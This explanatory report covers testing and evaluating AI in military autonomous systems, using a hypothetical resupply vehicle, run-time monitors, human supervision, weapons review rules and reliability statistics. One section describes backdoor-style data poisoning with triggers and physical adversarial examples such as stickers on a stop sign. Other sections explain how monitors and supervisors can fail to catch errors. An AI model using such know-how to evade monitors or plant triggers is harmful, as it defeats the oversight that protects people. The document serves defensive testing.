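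A system's physical parts can also affect how well its AI model performs. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center describes a virtual testbed that combines a simulated lens and camera with a real object-detection model. Researchers damaged pixels, dimmed the images, and doubled or halved the resolution, all of which affected the detector's performance even though its task stayed the same. The researchers say the testbed still needs calibration, ideally against a real detection system, so it demonstrates a test method but doesn't provide failure rates for a fielded sensor.

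Live data usually covers only a small part of the conditions that testers want to simulate. According to the guidebook, statistical methods cannot validate a simulation under conditions with no live data if the system's behavior there may be highly nonlinear. Those conditions include many of the dangerous encounters that testers most want to simulate.

One solution is to use the simulator to choose real tests, then use the results to correct the simulator. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) presents a method that learns where the simulator over- or underestimates the risk, then picks real tests that are likely to fail and different from one another. On driving, robot manipulation and four-legged walking tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

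Evidence from civilian vehicles is also relevant to the resupply vehicle. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) reports that researchers working with the car-parts maker DENSO validated an open-source search tool on automated emergency braking in two simulators. The white paper argues that the tool could also look for failures in military drones caused by jamming or false navigation signals. The search procedure would probably transfer, but someone would still have to build and validate a simulator for drones under jamming.

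### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system has some property for every input in a defined set. A toy detector shows how this works. Its only input is the brightness x of one patch of the image, and it has two neurons:

- A = max(0, 2x − 0.5)
- B = max(0, 2x − 0.9)

The score is 0.5 + A − B, and the vehicle brakes if the score is above 0.6. Testers want to prove that it brakes whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.6.

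Over that range, A lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and B between 0 and 0.3. Combining the lowest A with the highest B gives a score of 0.5, which is too low to prove that the vehicle always brakes. But A is lowest when x is 0.4 and B is highest when x is 0.6, so those two values can't occur together. A verifier can split the range at 0.45, where B switches on. Below that point the score is 2x, which is at least 0.8. Above it, the score is always 0.9. The vehicle therefore brakes at every brightness in the range, including untested values.

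Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. With 30 such neurons there could be over a billion, so practical tools use rough bounds to dismiss most cases without examining them. The Department of Defense guidebook gives a network of 10,000 neurons as its example of what is feasible, but that example dates from 2018. Tools have since improved, and in 2022 an annual competition for them included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the properties to prove allowed small changes in only one pixel, while others allowed small changes in all of them. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be unless one also knows how much of the input may vary.

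*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The organizers ran all the verification tools on hardware of equal cost, and teams had to choose their settings before seeing the final tests. This makes the comparison fair, but a military program still has to find out whether any of the tools can handle its own model and the property it needs to verify.

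Stating the property to be proved is often the bigger problem. Testers can define "every image that differs from this photograph by at most one brightness level per pixel". For a frame with three million numbers, that set contains up to 3³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ images, far more than anyone could test, though they all look the same to a person. But nobody knows how to define "every image of a soldier lying in snow" as a range of pixel values. A proof about the photograph rules out one kind of brittleness around it, but the detector might still miss the soldier from a meter to the left.

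The guidebook also notes that most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Rounding errors can add up in a large model, especially if engineers have compressed it to use less precise numbers.

Formal verification is easier to use on the conventional software around the model. For the resupply vehicle, engineers could try to prove that "proceed" never switches off braking for a new detection. That property involves only a few commands and states. A proof would cover every possible order of events in the software's design, whereas the track test covers only the case where a child appears after one second.

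### Poisoned data and deceptive inputs

An enemy may try to create the conditions in which a model fails. One method is data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data so that the model learns something harmful. Another is to give a trained model a deceptive input, often called an adversarial example, that is designed to make it give the wrong answer.

Poisoning is hard to find with ordinary tests because the model may work normally until its input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger appears in one image in 100,000, a random test set of 10,000 images has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Testers should find out who could have changed each batch of training data and check whether its labels are right. They can also train a second model on data from a separate source and look for inputs on which the two models' outputs differ. This comparison will miss the poisoning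 if the attacker tampered with both sources or if the test images never contain the trigger.

Digital tests are an inexpensive way to start testing deceptive inputs, but an enemy's changes have to work on a real object at various distances and angles. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their image classifier misread the sign in 84.8% of the video frames, compared with 100% of the images taken in the laboratory. The experiment shows that such attacks can work in real driving conditions. The rate applies to that classifier and sign, and a vehicle that combined several frames or sensors might do better or worse.

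A low average error rate gives little assurance against an enemy who can choose the worst case every time. The test report should state what the attacking team knew about the model, how many attempts it had and how often it succeeded. A team with one afternoon and no access to the model may miss failures that a better-equipped enemy would find. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends repeating adversarial tests as testers learn more about the system, and warns that their assumptions about the enemy may be wrong.

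Testers also have to measure what the whole vehicle does. A pattern that hides someone from the resupply vehicle's camera may not hide them from a laser scanner, in which case the vehicle would still stop. But if the scanner's software ignores any object that the camera doesn't confirm, the pattern could defeat both the camera and the scanner.

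## Testing run-time monitors and human supervision

Some of a learned model's failures will first appear in the field, however hard testers search for them. Designers can limit the harm by having a simpler controller or a person take over when the model is likely to be wrong. Testers then have to check whether the takeover works.

### A learned controller and a trusted backup

Run-time assurance is a design with three parts. A learned controller does the job most of the time. A simpler controller performs less well, but engineers understand its behavior and can test it thoroughly. A decision module monitors the system in use and selects which controller to use. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI describes this design as a common choice for models that perform well on average but sometimes fail badly at critical moments.

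On the resupply vehicle, the learned controller would drive at up to 20 kilometers per hour using the vision model. The backup could be a short conventional program that drives at 5 kilometers per hour and stops for anything solid that a laser scanner detects. It would stop for every bush, but at that speed the brakes need only 0.2 meters to stop the vehicle.

The decision module can work in two different ways. In one, an input monitor estimates whether the model is dependable at that moment. It might check whether the image resembles the training images, the output is in the usual range, and a tiny change to the image would change the output.

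A wrapper checks the physical situation, regardless of how the model reached its answer. The resupply vehicle's wrapper could take over whenever the scanner detects an object closer than the vehicle's stopping distance. At full speed with a half-second lag, that distance is 5.9 meters, with 2.8 meters traveled during the lag and 3.1 meters while braking.

The wrapper has an advantage over the input monitor when a soldier is lying in shade. If the training images included plenty of shade, the input monitor may not flag the picture as unusual, even though the model has missed the soldier. The wrapper uses the scanner, which doesn't depend on the picture. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems adds that a wrapper can work with any algorithm that fits its interface, so engineers can keep the wrapper when they retrain the model.

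The hard part is defining the safe boundary. On wet grass, braking might slow the vehicle by only 2.5 meters per second squared, which raises the distance needed to 9.0 meters. A wrapper set for dry gravel would intervene about 3 meters too late.

### What testers have to verify

The guidebook on AI lists six things to check. The tests in the table are examples for the resupply vehicle.

| What testers must verify | Example test |
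|---|---|
| The monitor recognizes when the model is and isn't dependable | Stage encounters that are known to fool the detector, mixed with easy ones |
| Switching is timely and reliable in both directions | Measure the time from the first bad frame to braking, and check the return to normal driving |
| The backup does the job well enough | Drive the whole route on the backup alone |
| The parts do not interact harmfully | Drive for an hour in patchy dust and count the switches |
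| A human backup can cope | Hand over to a supervisor late in a shift |
| The system has enough power and cooling | Run both controllers on a hot day and check that the frame rate holds |

Making the input monitor more accurate can also make it slower to react. To avoid reacting to a single odd frame, designers might have the monitor wait for several suspect frames in a row. Suppose the vehicle is traveling at full speed when a person comes into view 10 meters ahead, and the camera takes ten frames a second. If the monitor waits for five frames, the vehicle travels 2.8 meters during the wait and another 2.8 during the lag. That leaves 4.4 meters, which is enough to stop. If the monitor waits for ten frames, only 1.7 meters are left, and the vehicle hits the person at about 14 kilometers per hour.

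The parts of a system can interact harmfully even when each one works. For example, suppose dust blurs the image at 20 kilometers per hour, so the monitor switches control from the model to the backup. The vehicle slows, the image sharpens, and the monitor switches back. The vehicle then speeds up, and the cycle repeats. A common remedy is to return control to the model only after it has looked dependable for several seconds. The command limits on the XQ-58A jet had a related weakness because they missed unsafe combinations.

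Testers also need to check whether the backup is safe in every situation. Stopping is usually the right response for a ground vehicle, but not on a railway crossing or under fire, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

### Missed alarms and needless handovers

An input monitor gives a score, and designers choose the threshold at which it hands over control. A lower threshold catches more of the model's dangerous misses but interrupts the vehicle more often when nothing is wrong.

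Suppose that without a monitor the resupply vehicle would fail to stop in 10 of every 1,000 encounters, and the specification allows only one failure. The backup stops in time in 99% of the encounters handed to it. Each unnecessary handover makes the vehicle creep for 100 meters, which delays it by 54 seconds. The detection and handover rates below are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

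| Threshold | Dangerous misses caught | Needless handovers per 10 km | Failures to stop per 1,000 encounters | Time for 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 60% | 0.2 | 4.1 | 30 minutes |
| High | 90% | 2 | 1.1 | 32 minutes |
| Low | 95% | 6 | 0.6 | 35 minutes |
| Very low | 98% | 20 | 0.3 | 48 minutes |

Catching 90% of the misses does not cut ten failures to one, because the backup also fails occasionally. The low threshold meets the specification but adds five minutes to each trip. The very low threshold halves the failures again, but the vehicle spends 13 more minutes on a road where an enemy may be watching. If every handover also alerts a supervisor who watches five vehicles, the low threshold produces an alert about every 70 seconds.

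The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a safety system for human pilots, gave even more weight to avoiding needless interventions. The system, which the US Air Force began fielding on the F-16 in 2014, takes over and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not impede" and "avoid collisions". This order makes sense because pilots tend to switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

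Getting trustworthy numbers for the resupply vehicle's table would be slow. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 95% of dangerous misses, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. At ten misses per 1,000 encounters, that takes about 5,900 ordinary encounters. Testers can save time by staging scenes in which the detector has failed before. They can also inject a false "path clear" signal into the driving computer. This tests the wrapper and the switch well, but it reveals little about an input monitor, because the image itself is normal.

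### Flight tests with a safety net

Run-time assurance also lets testers try risky behavior earlier, since a trusted controller can recover the vehicle. A prominent example is the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, so researchers can load a new controller without rebuilding the plane.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had several teams train controllers for air combat, largely by reinforcement learning in simulation. These controllers first flew the X-62A in December 2022. If the aircraft exceeds set limits, automatic "safety trips" return control to the standard F-16 flight controls. The safety pilots on board can also disengage the learned controller with a switch.

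DARPA reported in April 2024 that the program had made 21 test flights by September 2023 while changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other while closing nose to nose at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never needed the switch during these fights. DARPA did not disclose which aircraft won.

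At that closing speed, two aircraft cover 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot alone could hardly have protected against a collision, so the planned separation and the automatic limits mattered a great deal. The flights are strong evidence that a learned controller can fly a fighter close to another aircraft inside such safeguards, but weak evidence about how often it would need intervention. Even if no pilot had stepped in on any of the 21 flights, a true intervention rate of 13% per flight would still be plausible. The software also kept changing, so the flights did not all test the same controller.

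Later tests moved toward operational aircraft:

- **Gripen E.** Between May 28 and June 3, 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab made three flights with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing. Centaur maneuvered the fighter in simulated combat beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, its opponent was a real Gripen D. A safety pilot was on board, and the Gripen E keeps its flight-critical software separate from its tactical software, so engineers can change the tactics without touching the flight controls.
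- **YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A.** These uncrewed jets, which General Atomics and Anduril built to accompany US fighters, first flew in August and October 2025. In February 2026, the Air Force announced that it had added mission software from outside suppliers to both. According to the supplier Collins Aerospace, the YFQ-42A carried out commands from a person on the ground for more than four hours with its software.

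An uncrewed jet has no one on board who can intervene, so safety depends more on its run-time monitor and radio link. Flight hours are a poor measure of how well either works. An evaluator would want to know how often the monitor took over, how many of those takeovers were needless, and how long the aircraft took to reach a safe state.

### Whether a supervisor can step in

The guidebook on autonomous systems distinguishes three levels of human involvement, each with a different test focus. When a person must approve an action ("in the loop"), testers check whether the display supports an informed decision. When a person watches and can intervene ("on the loop"), they check whether the system alerts that person and whether the person responds in time. When nobody supervises ("out of the loop"), they check whether the system stays within the commander's intent.

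The resupply vehicle's supervisor is on the loop. Suppose it takes 1.8 seconds on average for the supervisor to see a person on the video feed, realize that the vehicle isn't slowing and press "stop", and for the brakes to respond. At 20 kilometers per hour the vehicle travels 10 meters in that time, so it reaches a person first visible at 10 meters just as the brakes come on. The supervisor could prevent a collision only at about 16 kilometers per hour or slower.

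Even that figure is too optimistic, because half of all reactions may be slower than average. If one reaction in 20 takes more than 3 seconds, the vehicle must stay below 11 kilometers per hour for the supervisor to succeed 95% of the time. Testers should therefore report the slow end of the reaction-time distribution as well as the mean.

A supervisor's reaction time depends on what else they are doing. Testers can measure workload with NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate six aspects of a task, such as mental demand and time pressure. Because people judge their own workload imperfectly, testers often add a small second task, such as answering radio calls, and check when performance on that task drops.

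Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. Testers can measure it by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking the supervisor where the people near the vehicle are, why it slowed down and what it will do at the next bend. A supervisor who can answer only the first question is likely to notice a problem too late.

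Supervisors' trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability under the current conditions. Before each approach, testers can ask supervisors how likely the vehicle is to stop by itself, then compare their answers with the results. The following example gives hypothetical results for the resupply vehicle.

| Conditions | Supervisors' average prediction | Vehicle stopped by itself |
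|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 97% | 99% |
| Dusk | 95% | 90% |
| Falling snow | 92% | 70% |

These supervisors know that snow makes things worse but badly underestimate how much. Training could correct that, or the display could show a warning in snow. A general question such as "Do you trust the vehicle?" would not reveal the problem.

Testers must also count missed interventions separately from needless ones. Suppose that in 200 simulated approaches the vehicle would handle 190 correctly and hit someone in the other ten. A supervisor who never intervenes is right 95% of the time but prevents no collisions. A supervisor who prevents nine of the ten collisions but also stops the vehicle needlessly 19 times is a much better safeguard, despite being right only 90% of the time.

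A test like this still overstates how well supervisors would catch failures in service, because a failure every 20 approaches keeps them alert, but a vehicle that just met its specification would fail only about once every 50 days. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within about half an hour. A test program can't have supervisors watch for 50 days per failure, but it can run full shifts, with failures late in some and none in others.

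### An experiment on over-reliance

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested what happens when a usually reliable aid fails. Students did a simulated flying task that included watching gauges and responding to events. Some had a computer aid that prompted them when an event occurred. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

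On a few occasions the aid gave no prompt when it should have. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and had to watch the gauges. On other occasions, the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted. The students followed the bad advice about 65% of the time.

In both cases, the screen showed everything the students needed, so adding information to a display may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. The exact percentages won't apply to military supervisors, who have more training and more at stake. But a related experiment by Mosier and colleagues found both kinds of error in airline pilots too, so it is risky to assume that professionals don't make them.

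The comparison with an unaided group is worth copying for the resupply vehicle. One group of supervisors would watch video with the detector's boxes drawn around people, and another would watch the same video without boxes. If the first group misses more of the people whom the detector misses, the boxes are weakening human supervision in the cases where it is needed.

### Two reviews for autonomous weapons

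The rules for human supervision are most formal for machines that can use force. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the resupply vehicle. An armed version that chose its own targets would need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

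The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins the second.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the controls, tactics and training achieve this |
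| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | The safeguards are in place, along with a way to monitor changes in conditions, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability, effectiveness and suitability under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed these qualities, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
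| Operators | No separate item | Trained operators can readily understand the system, see its status, and switch functions on and off |
| Law and ethics | A preliminary legal review, and plans to follow the AI ethical principles | A completed legal review, and use consistent with the principles |

The first review also covers limits on where and for how long the weapon may engage. If the weapon can't stay within them, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Officials must check that the design and intended use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

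The directive sets no maximum rate of unintended engagements, but it requires testing to match the "potential consequences" of one. The research office oversees minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive also states that minimizing failures does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target, which would make the weapon useless.

Weapons exempt from the senior reviews include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend a base or crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, as long as those systems target objects rather than people. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records that Congress has enacted a provision on notification of such waivers. Weapons that skip the reviews through an exemption or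 waiver must still undergo realistic testing, which the directive separately requires for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon it covers.

Experiments do not count as fielding under the directive, and in 2023 an official told Breaking Defense that the policy did not cover science and technology work, including field experiments. An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A working group can advise on whether that has happened, but only if the responsible military service or agency asks, and a service under pressure to field a retrained model has little incentive to do so.

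### A directive under revision

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the directive was last updated in January 2023. On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary 90 days, until September 3, to issue a new version and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision schedule. On July 24, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. A program office should therefore check which edition applies before relying on the 2023 wording.

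The memorandum calls for AI to be controllable, which it defines as being able to track what a system does and the results, and to correct problems when necessary. A run-time monitor could meet that definition with no person involved. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A monitor whose maker could change its threshold remotely would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

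Sources disagree about how much human control the policy requires. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that the Pentagon's January AI memorandum had "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment. But nobody had amended the directive, which still contained that requirement. In June a defense official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop". That is too strong if it means that a person approves every engagement, since the directive exists partly to govern weapons that engage targets without that approval.

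In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether the 90-day deadline allowed enough analysis. Congress may also write its own rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that a Senate committee had backed a framework that stresses human judgment while urging wider use of autonomous weapons. The House committee's bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. As of early December 2026, Congress had not agreed on a final bill.

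### When the person is a safeguard in name only

Critics object that a person in the loop may only appear to be in control. An operator who has a few seconds to decide, sees information the machine has already filtered, and is used to its recommendations being correct will nearly always agree with it. The operator then prevents few of the machine's errors but is still blamed for them.

The US Patriot air defense system is the usual example. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and a British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The following month, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. A Defense Science Board task force later noted that the Patriot was largely automatic and its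 operators had learned to trust the software.

This history casts doubt on an exemption in Directive 3000.09, which spares supervised systems that defend bases against missiles from senior review, partly because an operator can intervene. These systems must still go through realistic testing. A test with only hostile targets would miss the main danger, so testers need to include friendly aircraft that the system misclassifies and count how often crews hold their fire.

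Defenders of human control reply that people exercise judgment well before a weapon fires. A commander can decide where it may operate, for how long and against what targets, and can keep it away from an area with friendly aircraft. This is a good argument that people can exercise judgment over the mission, but a much weaker one that they can catch unforeseen errors within seconds.

For those errors, it is better to treat the supervisor as a component with a measurable failure rate and to change the design if that rate is too high. In the fault tree for the resupply vehicle, the supervisor failed to step in nine times out of ten, so collisions occurred in about 0.9 of every 1,000 encounters. At 10 kilometers per hour, the supervisor would have 3.3 seconds to brake instead of 1.2. If tests at that speed showed only two failures in ten, mostly from inattention, the collision rate would drop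 to about 0.2 per 1,000 encounters. If the supervisor still failed nine times in ten, the program should stop counting the supervisor as a safeguard in its safety case.

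## Measuring reliability

A safety case for the resupply vehicle needs failure rates for its brakes, its camera and its person detector. Military testers have measured the reliability of parts like brakes for decades, but the usual method does not work well for a learned model.

### Mean time between failures

The usual measure is the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is total operating time divided by the number of failures. If ten vehicles run for 95 hours each and have ten failures between them, the MTBF is 95 hours.

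When failures occur at a constant average rate, the chance of completing a mission of length t without one is

R(t) = exp(−t / MTBF).

Rearranging gives the required MTBF, −t / ln R. A 90% chance of completing a 10-hour mission therefore requires an MTBF of 10 / 0.105, or about 95 hours. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance for people writing test plans, uses the example of a howitzer that must have a 75% chance of completing an 18-hour mission, which requires an MTBF of 62.5 hours.

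A vehicle with an MTBF of 95 hours has only a 37% chance, or exp(−1), of running for 95 hours without failing. MTBF is easy to misread as the time a system will usually last. DOT&E calculated that a bomb needs an MTBF of 199 hours for a 99% chance of surviving a two-hour flight under an aircraft. It then called a 200-hour requirement unreasonable because no bomb flies for more than 50 hours. But the requirement is about right if commanders need that 99% chance, and even with an MTBF of 200 hours, 22% of bombs would fail within 50 hours of flight.

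In December 2024, the Department of Defense canceled the guidebook containing this advice. The department manual that replaced it requires test plans to include measures of reliability for both hardware and software, but leaves the details to other guidance.

The formula assumes that a part is no more likely to fail in its 500th hour than in its fifth. This is roughly true of much equipment after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in. A British defense reliability manual on the website of the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS) makes the same assumption in its standard test plans and tells users to seek advice if they cannot support it.

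### Why the formula fits a learned model poorly

Unlike brake pads, a model does not wear out, because its parameters do not change with use. Like ordinary software, it fails when it receives an input that it gets wrong, so its failure rate depends on where the vehicle goes and whom it encounters there. A vehicle left switched on in an empty depot for a week adds 168 hours to its operating time without having to detect a person.

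Failures also cluster. Suppose the resupply vehicle makes 100 missions of ten hours each and has ten failures, for an MTBF of 100 hours. The formula gives a 90% chance of completing a mission. But if all ten failures happened on the only two foggy missions, the vehicle completed the other 98 without a failure. The 90% figure is then too low for a unit in a dry region and much too high for one on a foggy coast.

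### Failures per encounter

Testers already use a different measure for equipment that is used only once. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of defense testing, lists MTBF for systems that crews repair and failure frequency for one-shot devices. A fuse, for example, either ignites or doesn't, and its hours in storage don't count toward this measure. A person detector also either works or fails each time it is needed, even if that is 20 times a day, so it makes sense to count its failures per demand. For the resupply vehicle, a demand is one encounter with a person in its path.

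Let p be the probability that the vehicle fails to stop in an encounter. If encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The specification allows one failure per 1,000 encounters, so testers want a test that a vehicle with p = 0.001 would pass no more than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) = −2.996 / −0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2.

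The vehicle therefore has to complete 2,995 encounters without a failure, or roughly 3 / p, where p is the probability of failure in each encounter. To allow one failure, testers add the probability of exactly one failure in n encounters, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the probability of none, which raises the requirement to about 4,740 encounters.

Here, "95% confidence" means that a vehicle that only just met the limit, or was worse, would have at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that a vehicle that passed has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely the vehicle was to meet it in the first place.

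Allowing failures makes the test longer but fairer to a good vehicle.

| Failures allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | About 7,750 | 46% | 99% |

Statisticians call the chance of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. The zero-failure test has a consumer's risk of 5%, but its producer's risk is 78% for a vehicle twice as reliable as required. DOT&E set no standard values for either risk and told programs to justify their own.

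At ten minutes each, 2,995 encounters take about 500 hours, which a program could manage, but stricter limits would take far longer to test. Under MIL-STD-882E, the risk of a fatal collision counts as Remote over the vehicle's life if the vehicle fails to stop no more than about once in 3.7 million encounters. Showing that with 95% confidence would take 11 million failure-free encounters, or about 210 years of nonstop testing on one track.

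The count also depends on what testers score as a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. Suppose a safety supervisor presses "stop" in five of the 2,995 encounters, before anyone can tell whether the vehicle would have stopped by itself. If testers score those runs as successes, they credit the vehicle with stops the supervisor made. Discarding the runs would probably remove the hardest ones from the test. The safest rule is to score them as failures unless a replay shows that the vehicle had already begun to brake, and testers should agree on the rule before the first run.

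### Trials that are too alike or in the wrong places

The zero-failure rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent the conditions of use. Either assumption can easily fail.

If testers set up 30 scenes and drive through each one 100 times without changing the dummy, light or background, a detector that succeeds on the first pass through a scene will probably succeed on the other 99. In the extreme case, the 3,000 runs contain only 30 independent results, which are too few to show a failure rate below about one in ten.

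Test results may not reveal that runs depend on one another, because if no run fails, testers have no failures to examine for clustering. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use two unknown probabilities, the chance that a run fails and the chance that it fails when the previous run did. The two are equal if runs are independent. Assessors state before the test how confident they are that runs depend on one another. This at least makes the assumption visible, but it is easier to change the scene between runs.

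Suppose the test runs are independent but their mix of lighting conditions doesn't match service. The vehicle fails in one encounter per 100 at dusk and one per 10,000 by day. Testers prefer to work by day, so only 1% of their encounters are at dusk, compared with 20% in service.

| | Share at dusk | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Service | 20% | 1 in 480 |

The vehicle has a 55% chance of passing the zero-failure test, although it would fail in service at twice the permitted rate. Testers can correct this by matching the test to the mix of conditions expected in service, or by measuring each condition separately and weighting the results. Both methods require a good estimate of how often each condition occurs, which an army may not have for a place where it has never operated.

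Testers sometimes want results faster than a representative mix provides. With hardware, they can run parts hotter or harder than normal, then apply known laws of aging to estimate reliability in ordinary use. Pan and colleagues describe equivalents for AI: more tasks per hour, corrupted or adversarial inputs, and harsh conditions such as bad weather. Running more tasks per hour changes little about what the results mean. The other two methods expose weaknesses sooner but, like a search for rare failures, don't give a failure rate for ordinary service.

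### Reliability growth

Programs rarely meet their reliability requirement at the first attempt. They test, find the causes of failures, fix them and test again, and reliability growth models describe how quickly this improves the system. A common model gives the expected number of failures after t hours of testing as

N(t) = a × tᵇ.

Failures come at a constant rate if b is 1 and become rarer over time if b is below 1. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, a vehicle has 20 failures in its first 100 hours and only 20 more in the next 300. The MTBF at any moment is one divided by the slope of the curve, or √t hours in this example. It is 10 hours after 100 hours of testing and 20 after 400. Reaching the 95 hours needed for the 10-hour mission would take about 9,000 hours of testing.

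DOT&E's *Reliability Growth*, from the same canceled guidebook, asked programs for two curves. A planning curve shows the reliability a program expects at each stage, with time scheduled for fixing faults. A tracking curve shows the reliability testers measure. The target for operational testing should be higher than the requirement, since a system that barely meets a requirement will usually fail to demonstrate it. For vehicles with both hardware and software, DOT&E wanted programs to classify each failure as hardware or software and to rerun earlier tests after each software fix.

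The current manual still requires a growth strategy, but having one doesn't ensure that a system becomes reliable before the military fields it. The National Research Council found that the perceived urgency of fielding new equipment often led the department to accept systems that had not demonstrated adequate reliability.

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems applies growth curves to autonomy. It suggests plotting major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time, then using the trend to estimate when the system will be good enough. A curve that flattens too early shows that a program needs more work or money. The guidebook warns that testers can choose an unsuitable model, estimate its parameters badly or violate its assumptions, and that most growth models ignore changes in the environment.

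Ignoring the environment can make reliability appear to grow when it hasn't. Suppose the resupply vehicle fails in 15 of every 1,000 encounters at night and one of every 1,000 by day. In the first month of testing, half of the encounters are at night, and in the third month only a tenth are. The measured rate falls from 8 failures per 1,000 encounters to 2.4, even though the vehicle hasn't improved. Plotting the day and night rates separately would show that neither changed.

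Retraining also makes reliability harder to measure. Strengthening a cracked bracket leaves the other brackets unchanged, so the repair normally removes one source of failure, but retraining can change every parameter in a model. A detector retrained on pictures of people in snow may improve in snow and get worse at dusk. Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a kind of repair whose effect engineers have to check by comparing failure rates before and after. They cite an experiment by Faddi and coauthors, who attacked an image classifier with altered pictures while retraining it. Its accuracy could fall and then recover, so a curve that only rises cannot describe it.

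Even a large improvement in reliability can be hard to detect. If retraining halves the failure rate from 10 to 5 per 1,000 encounters, and testers stage 1,000 encounters with each version, the expected difference is five failures with a standard error of about four. The testers could easily see no improvement. With 3,000 encounters per version, the expected difference is 15 failures with a standard error of about seven, which is just enough to be fairly convincing. A program that retrains every month is unlikely to stage that many encounters each time.

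### Combining simulation with live tests

Bayesian methods let testers use evidence from outside the test. Testers begin with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about the failure rate before the test. The prior can come from simulation, developmental tests, engineering analysis or similar systems. The test results update the prior to a posterior, which directly gives the probability that the vehicle meets its limit.

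In a simple version, testers start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After m failure-free encounters, the probability that the true rate exceeds p is (1 − p)ᵐ⁺¹. For p = 0.001, this probability falls below 5% after 2,994 failure-free encounters, almost the same number as before.

Suppose the vehicle has also completed 20,000 simulated encounters without a failure. Testers don't trust the simulator completely, so they count ten simulated encounters as one live one. The simulated runs then count as 2,000 live encounters, and 994 remain to be staged on the track.

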